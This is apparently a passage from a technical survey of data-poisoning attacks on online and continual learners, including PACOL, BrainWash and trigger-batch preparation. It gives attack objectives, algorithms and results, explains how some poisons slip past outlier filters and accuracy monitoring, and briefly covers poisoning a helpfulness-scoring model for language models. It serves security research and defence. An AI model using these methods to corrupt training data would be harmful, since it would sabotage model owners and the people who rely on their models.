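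The pattern was similar in ten tests on real data, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. Model predictive control matched the clairvoyant attacker in the seven tests where it planned 80 steps ahead. In the other three it planned only 20 steps ahead, to save time, and DDPG did better. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours of planning on a desktop processor for 300 examples, or nearly five minutes each. Many real streams move faster than that, although DDPG does its computation beforehand. The victim models were also small, with at most 30 input features.

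Knowing the future was therefore worth little in these experiments. The theory promises much less than the experiments achieved. The bound given earlier on the extra cost of not knowing $P$ grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the error in the attacker's estimate of $P$. Suppose the clean stream draws at random from $N$ different examples and the attacker has seen $n$ draws. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

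$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big((N+1)\ln 2 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)}$$

This bound on the extra cost shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the experiments, $\delta = 0.05$ and only 100 different examples, the attacker would need about 1.4 million draws before the bound fell below the largest possible total cost. In the real-data tests, the attacker started with 1,000 draws, so the theorem does not explain the good results there.

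The fixed distribution is a more serious limitation. Zhang and colleagues created every real-data stream by sampling at random from one dataset, so past examples were always representative of future ones. The attacker replans at every step, so it could probably handle slow drift by using only recent examples. After a sudden change of task, its plans would be wrong until new examples had filled the pool. Replanning can't help if the attacker loses access when the task ends, which is the case Kang and colleagues consider.

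### When the greedy attacker does well

Margiotta and colleagues found, by contrast, that properly calibrated greedy attacks did almost as well as clairvoyant ones. The two papers differ in several ways, but their results most likely disagree because of how much weight the greedy attacker gives to the next model.

Suppose a learner estimates a mean with step size 0.01 from clean readings that are all 0. The attacker wants the estimate to be 1 and incurs a loss of $10(\theta - 1)^2 + a^2$ per step, where $\theta$ is the estimate and $a$ the altered reading. Holding the estimate at 0.91 minimizes this loss in the long run. An attacker who counts only the next estimate sees almost no benefit from a large alteration, because one step moves the estimate only a hundredth of the distance to the altered reading, and the estimate settles at 0.09. If the attacker multiplies the benefit by 100, roughly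 the number of steps over which a change persists, the estimate settles at 0.91.

*Attacks on Online Learners* uses a weight of this kind, which the attacker can calibrate on past data before the attack begins. A greedy attacker then plans only one step ahead, so the attack needs little enough computation to use on neural networks, where the clairvoyant calculation is infeasible.

The paper analyses attacks on labels in a simplified model. A "teacher" provides clean labels, a "student" with the same architecture learns from them, and an attacker moves each label a fraction $a$ of the way towards a chosen wrong one. The student uses each batch once. Let $d$ be the student's eventual distance from the teacher, scaled so that it is 0 if the student reproduces the clean labels and 1 if it reproduces the attacker's. For a linear student and very large batches, a constant $a$ leads to $d = a$.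 The attacker's long-run cost is then proportional to

$$(1-a)^2 + C\,a^2, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad a = d = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

where $C$ is the price of altering labels. The student therefore moves smoothly towards the attacker's target as alterations become cheaper, but its accuracy does not change smoothly. Suppose the attacker wants every answer reversed, so that a label of 1 becomes $1 - 2a$. At $a = 0.49$ the label is 0.02, and the student still gets the sign right. At $a = 0.51$ it is −0.02, and the student gets everything wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero at $C = 1$.

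The threshold is reached when the attacker has moved every label halfway to the wrong answer, which is a large perturbation. The result is more useful as a warning about monitoring, because a model can be close to collapse while its accuracy still looks perfect. The attacker must also keep poisoning the labels, since in the linear model the student returns to the teacher's answers at the same rate once clean labels resume.

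Small batches help a greedy attacker. With the same alteration for all $P$ examples in a batch, the average student ends at

$$d = \left(\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1\right)^{-1}$$

For $C = 1$, this gives $d = 0.75$ with one example per batch, 0.55 with ten and 0.5 with very many. The value falls because a single alteration has to suit the whole batch on average, while an attacker who handles examples one at a time can make the largest changes where they have the most effect. Choosing a separate alteration for each example brings $d$ back to 0.75 at any batch size. Clean data also lowers $d$, which falls to 0.09 if the attacker controls only a tenth of each very large batch.

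Margiotta and colleagues found the same collapse in accuracy on real images, in tasks that involved telling 1s from 7s and cats from dogs. They attacked logistic regression, a small convolutional network and the final layers of two larger pretrained networks, all trained to convergence on clean data before the attack started. The attacker could gradually shift the labels, which were numerical scores from a teacher network, and so had more control than one who can only swap "cat" for "dog". Margiotta and colleagues acknowledge that their data comes from a fixed distribution, so Kang and colleagues' second objection also applies here.

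### Preparing the model for a later batch

Pang and colleagues designed their attack against an owner who monitors accuracy and stops training when it declines. A steady attack would give the owner time to stop training, so they tried to do most of the damage in one update.

Let $L_{\text{val}}$ be the loss on clean validation data and $S_T$ the batch that is meant to do the damage, called the trigger batch. (Unlike a backdoor trigger, it acts during training.) After one step of size $\beta$ on this batch, the loss is approximately

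$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{T+1}) \approx L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) - \beta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^{\top}\,\nabla L(S_T;\theta_T)$$

An attacker who poisons only the trigger batch tries to make the inner product as negative as possible, much as in gradient matching. Pang and colleagues also use the earlier batches to move $\theta_T$ to a place where the inner product is lower still. They alter each earlier batch $S_t$ so that its gradient points along

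$$\nabla L(S_t;\theta_t) + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(S_T;\theta_t)\Big]$$

The first term is the gradient of the clean batch, which keeps the model's accuracy normal. The second term makes the model more vulnerable to the trigger batch, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Two models can make the same predictions but change by very different amounts when trained on the next example. Suppose a model predicts $uvx$, with parameters $u$ and $v$, and the correct slope $uv$ is 1. Then $u = v = 1$ and $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ both give perfect predictions. If each model takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on a false example with $x = 1$ and label 0, the first model's slope falls to 0.81 and the second's to −8.99. To exploit this, an attacker still has to find data that moves a real network into a state like the second model's without hurting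 its accuracy.

The largest drop in accuracy, the fall of more than 50 points described earlier, comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model by sending in gradients, and the attacker could alter those gradients directly. In the simulation of online learning, the attacker could alter only images, and the damage was much smaller. One update on a clean trigger batch raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points without preparation and lowered it by 4.0 points with preparation. When the trigger batch was also poisoned, with pixel changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, preparation increased the drop from 2.9 points to 11.0. A slightly larger drop of 12.0 points required raising the victim's momentum, a training setting that someone who only supplies data can't change.

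When the attacker controlled only a tenth of each batch, the drop was still 6.2 points, about half the 12.0-point drop under full control in the same comparison. But the victim had already trained for 40 epochs on clean data, so it wasn't a single-pass learner from the start.

Even in the federated simulation, the attack did not always need preparation. If the server accepted gradients of any size, the attacker could reduce accuracy to 10% just by scaling up one poisoned batch. Preparation helped when the server limited gradient size. At a moderate limit, the unprepared attack never brought accuracy below 70%, while the prepared one brought it to 21%. A much stricter limit kept accuracy above 76% but also slowed ordinary training.

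This attack needs some foresight too, because the attacker computes the preparation against a particular trigger batch. To use a clean batch instead of supplying one, the attacker has to know in advance what it will contain. The attacker also needs the victim's current parameters at every step. Pang and colleagues tested the attack only while the victim kept learning from the same dataset.

### Worst-case guarantees and newer attacks

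Experiments can show that an attack works but not that a stronger one is impossible. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use the control view to calculate the most damage any adaptive attacker could do. Their attacker sees the learner's entire history and replaces each incoming example with a fixed probability. For any function $V$ of the parameters, the attacker's long-run average loss $\bar\ell$ satisfies

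$$\bar\ell \;\le\; \sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(\theta')\big] - V(\theta)\Big\}$$

where $z$ is the poisoned example, $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ the loss the attacker wants to raise. Over a long run, the increases and decreases in $V$ average out to zero, so the average loss can't exceed the largest value of the expression in braces. The defender then looks for the $V$ that gives the lowest bound.

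Bose and colleagues showed how to compute such bounds for mean estimation and linear classifiers. In tests on pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% poison, three simple attacks never did more damage than the bound allowed. Poor choices of step size and regularisation left the learner much more vulnerable. They also applied the method to a linear model that scores how helpful a language model's answers are, a plausible target because such scores often come from users.

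The guarantee does not cover Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, who knows the future examples and chooses which positions in the stream to poison. It also assumes that the clean data comes from a fixed distribution, so it does not apply when the task changes. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies sequences of tasks with a different, game-based model.

Progress on the attacks has been uneven. In 2025, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still listed online and accumulative poisoning as topics for future research. *Online AutoML* (2026) tests label flipping and added noise on tree-based learners that process data from connected devices. At the highest poisoning rate, the best learners with adversarial training kept F1 scores (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.904 and 0.933. These attacks involve no planning or adaptation, so the scores are weak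 evidence of how well the defence would work against the attackers described above.

*Learning to Attack* (2026) combines the batch and control approaches. Its victim is a contextual bandit, a system that repeatedly chooses among options, such as articles to show a reader, and learns from the outcome. The attacker fits a surrogate model to the victim's behaviour, so it doesn't need the victim's parameters, which Zhang and colleagues' attacker had to know. It then uses gradients through the surrogate to alter the information the victim sees in each round. Extra terms in the attacker's objective keep the alterations from looking unusual to a detector.

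For neural networks, the closest current case is test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adapting to the unlabelled inputs it receives. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) studies a model that an attacker and ordinary users query at the same time, and measures the damage by the errors on the ordinary users' inputs. According to *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), earlier studies found that a few poisoned inputs can substantially reduce accuracy. An attacker who wants to cause such errors immediately has little need to predict future data, even though these models are meant for changing conditions. Kang and colleagues' objections apply most strongly when the harm has to appear after the attacker's access has ended.

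## Gradient matching used to make a continual learner forget

Liu and Ditzler's PACOL attack adapts gradient matching to continual learners that train at length on each task. It slightly alters images in a new task to make the victim forget an earlier task. *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (Li and Ditzler, 2022) presented a simpler version a year earlier.

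### Mislabelled examples of an old task

PACOL starts from label flipping across tasks. Suppose the victim has learned to tell 0s from 1s and is now training on 8s and 9s. The attacker adds a few images of 0s and 1s with the wrong labels. In batch training, thousands of correctly labelled 0s and 1s would counteract the false labels, but in sequential training those examples are gone, and only the learner's protection against forgetting limits the damage.

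Let $X_{\text{old}}$ be the old images, $\tilde Y_{\text{old}}$ their wrong labels, and $X_{\text{new}}, Y_{\text{new}}$ the data of the current task. Leaving out any penalty or replay, one training step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{new}}, Y_{\text{new}};\theta) - \eta\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}}, \tilde Y_{\text{old}};\theta)}_{\text{malicious gradient}}$$

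The attacker doesn't have to optimise anything, and Li and Ditzler pick the wrong labels at random. They trained a network with EWC on handwritten digits, then on pictures of clothing, then on handwritten characters. When mislabelled digits made up 10% of the data for the later tasks, accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 4.8%. Guessing among ten digits would give 10%, which suggests that the network had learned the false labels. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) later used a related attack against tasks that the victim has yet to learn.

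But a 0 among 8s and 9s is easy to spot, and so is its wrong label. PACOL is meant to produce the malicious gradient without out-of-place images or wrong labels.

### Reproducing the gradient with correct labels

The attacker takes some images from the new task, leaves their labels alone and looks for small changes $\delta$ that solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \text{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{new}}+\delta,\, Y_{\text{new}};\theta),\;\; \nabla_\theta L(X_{\text{old}}, \tilde Y_{\text{old}};\theta)\Big)$$

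This attack uses the method of Witches' Brew, except that the gradient to match comes from many examples of a task instead of one target image.

A classifier with two weights shows why the method works and why it does less damage than label flipping. The classifier computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and converts it to a probability for class A. The old task depended on the second feature and left the weights at (0, 2.2), so the classifier gives the old input (0, 1) a 90% probability of its correct class, A. If the attacker flips this input's label to B, the gradient is (0, 0.9), which pushes $w_2$ down. The new task depends on the first feature, and a typical input of class B is (1, 0). If the attacker can change each feature by 0.1, the poison is (1, 0.1), still correctly labelled B, and its gradient is about (0.55, 0.055). This also pushes $w_2$ down, but only about a sixteenth as strongly.

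Clean examples of the new task have a 0 in the second feature, so they never push $w_2$ back, and the poison's small pushes add up. But these pushes shrink as the victim learns the new task. Once $w_1$ has reached −3, the classifier assigns 94% probability to the poison's label, and the push on $w_2$ is a tenth of what it was. A mislabelled old example keeps pushing hard until the classifier's prediction changes.

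The full algorithm runs as follows:

1. The attacker starts from the victim's parameters, or from those of a surrogate, and computes the gradient of the mislabelled old examples.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the poisoned images and moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that brings the two gradients closer, staying within $\epsilon$ of the original image. This step runs 40 times.
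3. The attacker trains the model on the poisoned images, recomputes the gradient of the mislabelled examples at the new parameters, and returns to step 2. Liu and Ditzler used ten of these loops against EWC and similar methods, and 15 against generative replay.

The 2022 version had no third step. It matched the gradients only at the parameters the victim had when the task began, which took 1.8 seconds on one GPU for a batch of 500 images. The loops are similar to MetaPoison's staggered surrogates but need less compute. They only approximate how the victim's parameters change during training, because the attacker's model trains only on poisoned data, while most of the victim's data is clean.

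The two versions also measure distance differently. The 2022 attack used cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients. A poison with the gradient (0, 0.09) would count as a perfect match for (0, 0.9), although it has a tenth of the effect. Liu and Ditzler kept cosine similarity for colour photographs but switched to Euclidean distance, which also counts size, for the variants of MNIST. In batch poisoning, *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) also accounts for size by combining both distances, and it retrains the model while the attacker is adjusting the poison.

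### How much the victim forgets

Liu and Ditzler trained their victim models on five tasks in sequence. The attacker targeted the first task by poisoning 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data in the fourth and fifth. In rotated MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, and the rotation angle differs between tasks. They split SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, into pairs of digits, as they did with MNIST. Besides EWC, they tested two related methods: online EWC, which keeps one running record of which parameters matter, and Synaptic Intelligence (SI), which estimates importance during training.

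The table gives final accuracy on task 1, in per cent, averaged over ten runs for the first three learners. The grey-box and black-box attackers use a surrogate and a separate sample of task 1.

| Victim and data | Budget | Clean | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 1% | 63.2 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% | 63.2 | 55.7 | 57.5 | 59.6 | 33.0 |
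| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 5% | 64.8 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated MNIST | 5% | 54.5 | 42.4 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 1% | 93.3 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 49.6 |
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 5% | 93.3 | 83.4 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 1% | 87.1 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 22.9 |
| Generative replay, split MNIST | 5% | 87.1 | 65.7 | 66.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
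| Generative replay, split SVHN | 1% | 71.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 35.5 |
| Generative replay, split SVHN | 5% | 71.0 | 59.8 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |
| Generative replay, split CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.3 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 77.3 | 76.9 |

The most impressive result is on split MNIST at 1% poisoning. Altering about 120 images in each of two tasks lowered the victim's accuracy by 15 points on a task it had finished long before. The other four tasks stayed within about three points of their clean accuracy, so an owner who watched only the current task would have seen nothing wrong.

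The same budget had almost no effect on split CIFAR-10. Label flipping failed there too, so PACOL had no effective gradient to copy. Several smaller drops in the table are hard to distinguish from noise. For EWC, the confidence intervals of the clean and white-box results overlap at 1%, and those of the clean and black-box results still overlap at 5%.

At the 5% budgets in the table, white-box PACOL does between an eighth and two fifths as much damage as label flipping, but still more than the 2022 attack. On rotated MNIST with 5% poison, the 2022 attack lowered task-1 accuracy by 4.1 points for EWC, 5.2 for online EWC and 3.1 for SI, even though it poisoned all four later tasks. PACOL's drops are roughly two to four times as large. The loops probably explain some of the difference, but the distance measure and the strength of the victims' penalties also changed.

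Liu and Ditzler say that white-box attacks cause the largest drop. This holds for the regularisation methods at 5%, but on split MNIST and split SVHN the black-box attacker did as well or better. An attacker who can train a surrogate on a sample of the old task may therefore gain little from seeing the victim's parameters, at least when the victim uses generative replay.

The PACOL paper also concludes that generative replay is more vulnerable than regularisation. Its rotated-MNIST results clearly support this for label flipping, but not for PACOL. At 5% poisoning, the white-box PACOL attack lowered accuracy by 9.9 points for the replay learner, 7.5 for EWC, and about 12 for each of the other two regularisation learners. The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels against replay, but by up to 25.5 against the others.

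Label flipping defeats replay surprisingly easily, given that replay supplies correct examples of the old task. If the replayed images cover the earlier tasks evenly, generated images of task 1 carry a fifth of the total weight during task 5, while the mislabelled originals at a 1% budget carry a five-hundredth. Accuracy on split MNIST falls to 22.9% even though the correct examples outweigh the false ones by a hundred to one. One possible explanation is that the network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones and applies the false labels only to real ones, which would include the test images. Nobody appears to have tested this.

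### What the weaker attack gains in stealth

PACOL's main advantage should be that it is harder to detect. Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of one task's data and let several standard filters remove up to 5% of it. One filter drops the examples farthest from the centre of their class. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the normal data, and an isolation forest flags examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The filters used either the raw images or "deep features", the activations in the model's last hidden layer after task 1. The table shows the percentage of the poison each filter caught when it removed 5% of the data. Removing images at random would catch 5%.

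| Filter | Input | Rotated MNIST (0 and 1), flipped | Rotated MNIST (0 and 1), PACOL | Split CIFAR-10, flipped | Split CIFAR-10, PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centre | Raw images | 98.5 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| Distance from class centre | Deep features | 96.4 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
| One-class support vector machine | Raw images | 67.1 | 17.9 | 52.5 | 16.9 |
| One-class support vector machine | Deep features | 66.0 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 57.7 |
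| Isolation forest | Deep features | 81.7 | 6.8 | 59.4 | 2.6 |

On the digits, PACOL's stealth clearly makes up for its weaker effect, because the simplest filter removes nearly all the mislabelled images but catches PACOL's only slightly more often than chance. On CIFAR-10, the one-class support vector machine caught more of PACOL's images than of the mislabelled ones when it used deep features, and most filters missed 40% or more of the mislabelled images. Label flipping usually does several times as much damage per image, so an attacker might still prefer it after losing half the poison. The victim's accuracy after filtering would settle which attack works better, but Liu and Ditzler don't report it.

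It is less clear whether a person would notice PACOL's changes. Liu and Ditzler call them imperceptible, but the limit of 25.5 brightness levels in the regularisation tests is three times the limit in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues.

A defender can also examine the model instead of the data. Pawlak and colleagues save the network before each task and compare its internal activations before and after training. If the difference grows faster from layer to layer than it did on an early task assumed to be clean, the owner restores the saved network and skips the task. They tested this on ordinary image corruptions such as blur. The method caught 80% of poisoned tasks when every class was corrupted and 60% when half the classes were. Overall accuracy in the two cases was 92.3% and 86.2%, but 92% of the tasks were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored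 92%. PACOL alters a few images in a hundred, so it would probably be harder to catch this way.

A simpler check is to keep some test images from every task. With 100 images of task 1, a drop in accuracy from 87% to 72% would be easy to notice. Some owners can't do this because privacy rules or storage limits force them to delete old data.

### Training a generator of harmful noise

*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) also assumes a model owner who has no old data and judges the model by its training accuracy on the new task. The attacker again alters new-task images to make the model forget a chosen earlier task, but unrolls the victim's training instead of matching gradients.

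The attacker trains a second network, $G_\xi$, that takes a clean image and outputs noise to add to it. Training alternates between two stages. First, a copy of the victim learns the new task from noisy images, with its EWC or SI penalty in place, and the attacker records its parameters along the way. Then the attacker goes back over the recorded parameters, simulates one training step from each, and checks what that step does to the target task $t$:

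$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta\Big[\ell\big(x_{\text{new}} + G_\xi(x_{\text{new}}),\, y_{\text{new}};\theta\big) + \Omega(\theta)\Big], \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \beta\,\nabla_\xi\Big[\ell(x_t, y_t;\theta') - \sum_{i\ne t,\,\text{new}} D_i(\theta')\Big]$$

$\Omega$ is the victim's penalty against forgetting, which this attack takes into account and PACOL does not. $D_i$ measures how much the model's answers on another old task $i$ have changed since before the new task began, so subtracting it confines the damage to task $t$.

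To first order, the generator learns to produce images whose gradient points against the gradient of the target task's correct labels. The gradient of PACOL's images should point along the gradient of the wrong labels. For a single example with two classes, these directions are the same, but the sizes differ. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 99%, the correct label's gradient has a factor of 0.01 and the wrong label's has a factor of 0.99. PACOL's reference gradient therefore gives the most weight to examples where the victim gives the correct label a high probability, while the correct-label gradient gives the most weight to examples where that probability is low.

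Han and colleagues tested the attack on permuted MNIST, where each of five tasks scrambles every digit's pixels in its own fixed way. The attack's noise in the fifth task reduced EWC's accuracy on the first task from 90.3% to 60.1%, and SI's from 91.0% to 51.9%. Random noise reduced EWC's accuracy only to 86.6% and did not hurt SI's. EWC's accuracy on the other tasks stayed above 93%. The attack lowered accuracy on the other earlier tasks by an average of 2.0 points with the term that protects them and 7.2 points without it, compared with 1.3 points in ordinary training.

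These drops are larger than PACOL's on rotated MNIST, but the attacker altered every image in the new task and could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the brightness range. The attack was much weaker on split MNIST, where EWC's accuracy on the first task fell from 43.2% to 38.3%. Random noise alone reduced it to 41.3%. Even without poisoning, the learner had forgotten most of what it knew, with 12.5% accuracy on the third task, so this test is weak evidence for or against the attack.

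### Why gradients are available here, and what they cost

Kang and colleagues' objection to gradient-based poisoning does not apply to these attacks, because the task they harm has already been learned. That task's data and a model trained on it already exist, so the attacker can compute how any change to the new images would affect performance on the old task. A white-box attacker also knows the parameters where training on the new task will start, as MetaPoison's attacker did against fine-tuned victims.

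The absence of clean old data also helps the attack. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted the images of one of the two classes in the third task of split CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the first two tasks hardly changed when a network trained on all the tasks together, but it fell from 62.3% to 43.8% by the end of training when a network learned the tasks in sequence with Learning without Forgetting, a method that keeps a network's old outputs stable without storing old examples.

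The victim models also made repeated passes over each task's data, much as a batch learner would. Li and Ditzler used ten epochs per task. Liu and Ditzler's regularisation tests used 5,000 updates of 128 images, which is about 11 passes if each rotated task contains all 60,000 MNIST images. PACOL's derivation uses a single gradient step, so it does not require repeated passes. But each step changes the model only slightly, and neither paper varied the number of passes, so the results do not show how much forgetting a single pass would cause.

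The white-box attacker needs the new task's data, the old task's data, and the victim's parameters at the start of every task to be poisoned. Han and colleagues' attacker has the current model and the data from all the tasks. Pawlak and colleagues consider such access unrealistic, and their comparison of attacks lists PACOL among those that need the trained model. However, only PACOL's white-box version needs it. The grey-box and black-box versions use a surrogate model instead, and on split MNIST they were no less effective.

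All versions need examples of the task the attacker wants the victim to forget. A supplier who contributed data for that task and kept a copy would have them, but an attacker who arrives later may not. BrainWash is an attempt to do without them.

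## BrainWash, a bilevel attack on a continual learner

PACOL and the noise generator of Han and colleagues both need examples of the task that the attacker wants the victim to forget. Those examples may no longer exist, since a learner that uses EWC discards each task's data when the task ends. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) extracts substitutes from the victim's model.

The BrainWash attacker has the model's current parameters and can alter the data for the next task, but has no earlier data and doesn't know which continual-learning method the victim uses. Abbasi and colleagues give the example of a home robot that learns its way around one room after another. The attacker tampers with the images of the newest room so that the robot forgets the others. Unlike PACOL, BrainWash targets all earlier tasks at once.

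In the main experiments, the victim is a task-incremental learner. Its network has a shared backbone with parameters $\theta$ and, for each task $t$, a separate output layer, or head, with parameters $\psi_t$.

### Reconstructing the old tasks

Model inversion runs a trained network in reverse. The attacker picks labels at random from an old task, keeps the network fixed and adjusts the pixels of a set of images until the network assigns them those labels. The head for each task shows how many classes it had. For $M$ images, the attacker minimises

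$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x^i,\hat y^i;\theta^*,\psi_t^*)+R_{\text{image}}(x^i)\Big]+\alpha R_{\text{stats}}(x^1,\dots,x^M)$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\psi_t^*$ are the victim's current parameters. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which are rare in photographs. The third uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that stores a running mean and variance of the activations it saw in training. The attacker penalises images whose activations have a different mean or variance.

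The extra terms matter because many inputs can produce the same output. Take the two-weight classifier from the PACOL example, which scores an input $(x_1, x_2)$ as $2.2x_2$ and gives the old task's typical input, (0, 1), a 90% probability of class A. An attacker who looks only for a high probability might end up with (5, 3) or (−2, 10). If the attacker adds a penalty of 0.11 times the squared length of the input, the best input is almost exactly (0, 1). With a penalty a tenth as strong, it is about (0, 1.8). That substitute is too long but has the right direction, and this classifier's gradient always lies along its input, so the attacker can still use it to tell which weight to change.

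The images from a real network probably don't have to look like the old photographs either, as long as they produce similar gradients.

### One simulated step of training

The attacker now adds noise $\delta^i$ to each image of the new task $T$, with the aim of raising the loss on the substitutes $\hat x_t^j$:

$$\max_{\|\delta^i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(\hat x_t^j,\hat y_t^j;\tilde\theta(\delta),\psi_t^*\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde\theta(\delta),\tilde\psi_T(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta,\psi_T}\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(x_T^i+\delta^i,y_T^i;\theta,\psi_T\big)$$

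The inner problem is plain fine-tuning on the poisoned task, with no penalty against forgetting, because the attacker doesn't know which penalty the victim uses.

Abbasi and colleagues unroll one training step, while MetaPoison unrolls two. The attacker starts from the victim's real backbone and a random head for the new task, takes one step on the poisoned images, and differentiates through that step to update the noise. The attacker then returns to the original backbone, draws another random head and repeats. The example settings in the published code, mint-vu's *Brainwash*, run this for 5,000 epochs.

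As in the attack by Han and colleagues, the attacker in effect looks for noise whose gradient points against the gradient of the old tasks' loss, measured here on the substitutes. A bilevel attack with one unrolled step is therefore, to a first approximation, a form of gradient matching.

Abbasi and colleagues call this attacker "reckless" because it ignores what happens to the new task. A "cautious" attacker expects the owner to check accuracy on that task, and subtracts a further term from the objective:

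$$\eta\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(x_T^i,y_T^i;\tilde\theta(\delta),\tilde\psi_T(\delta)\big)$$

This is the loss on the new task's clean images after training on the poisoned ones, and $\eta$ is the weight the attacker gives it. Suppose the old task's gradient is (0, 1), the new task's is (1, 0), and the poison's gradient has length 1. With a step size of 0.1, the reckless attacker raises the old loss by 0.1 and leaves the new loss unchanged. With $\eta = 1$, the cautious attacker raises the old loss by 0.071 and lowers the new one by the same amount. The cautious attacker gives up more damage to the old task when the two tasks are similar. If their gradients were identical, the attacker could not damage one task while improving the other.

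### How much the victims forgot

Abbasi and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks. They split CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, which each have 100 classes of photographs, into ten tasks each, and the 200-class tinyImageNet into 20, so every task had ten classes. They poisoned only the last task, but they altered every image in it.

They tested EWC and four related methods, all of which penalise changes to important parameters: Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), Riemannian Walk (RWALK), AFEC and ANCL. They measured forgetting by backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on each earlier task since the victim first learned it:

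$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(A_{T,i}-A_{i,i}\big)$$

Here $A_{t,i}$ is the accuracy on task $i$ after learning task $t$. A BWT of −20 means that accuracy on earlier tasks has fallen by an average of 20 percentage points. Each cell below gives BWT, then accuracy on clean images of the last task. The last column averages all 15 combinations of method and dataset, including those not shown.

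| Noise in the last task | EWC, CIFAR-100 | EWC, miniImageNet | EWC, tinyImageNet | ANCL, CIFAR-100 | RWALK, CIFAR-100 | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 / 68.3 | −3.9 / 56.8 | −0.4 / 53.0 | −0.1 / 81.5 | −6.0 / 70.1 | −3.6 / 62.1 |
| Random, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −5.1 / 67.0 | −1.5 / 64.2 | 0.7 / 52.6 | −0.2 / 80.4 | −5.1 / 68.5 | −3.7 / 61.3 |
| Cautious, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −9.5 / 58.8 | −15.0 / 42.5 | −5.8 / 39.2 | −0.9 / 61.7 | −16.3 / 55.8 | −11.2 / 47.4 |
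| Reckless, $\epsilon=0.1$ | −12.6 / 51.0 | −23.1 / 28.3 | −7.1 / 35.6 | −4.4 / 64.9 | −14.5 / 62.8 | −14.2 / 40.8 |
| Random, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −12.2 / 57.5 | −14.6 / 58.0 | −7.3 / 44.6 | −3.6 / 68.5 | −25.5 / 48.8 | −13.7 / 49.0 |
| Cautious, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −24.7 / 42.2 | −27.9 / 32.2 | −28.4 / 11.6 | −6.2 / 53.8 | −32.5 / 47.0 | −24.4 / 34.9 |
| Reckless, $\epsilon=0.3$ | −29.1 / 25.5 | −34.4 / 22.5 | −25.9 / 16.2 | −30.4 / 44.3 | −21.6 / 53.5 | −27.1 / 26.9 |

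The results at the smaller noise limit are better evidence for the method. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, random noise caused almost no extra forgetting on average, while the reckless attack added 10.6 points per earlier task. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the attack did more damage, but random noise accounted for over 40% of the average increase. Against RWALK on CIFAR-100, random noise caused more forgetting than the reckless attack. A limit of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by 76 of 255 brightness levels, more than nine times the limit in the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, so the noise would be easy to see.

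The cautious attacker still lowered accuracy on the new task by about 15 points on average at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 27 at $\epsilon = 0.3$. An owner with clean test images and a rough idea of what accuracy to expect would notice either drop, but many owners have neither. Pawlak and colleagues point out that a continual learner's validation images usually come from the same supplier as the training images. In their experiments with corrupted tasks, accuracy on such images looked reasonable while accuracy on clean ones was much lower.

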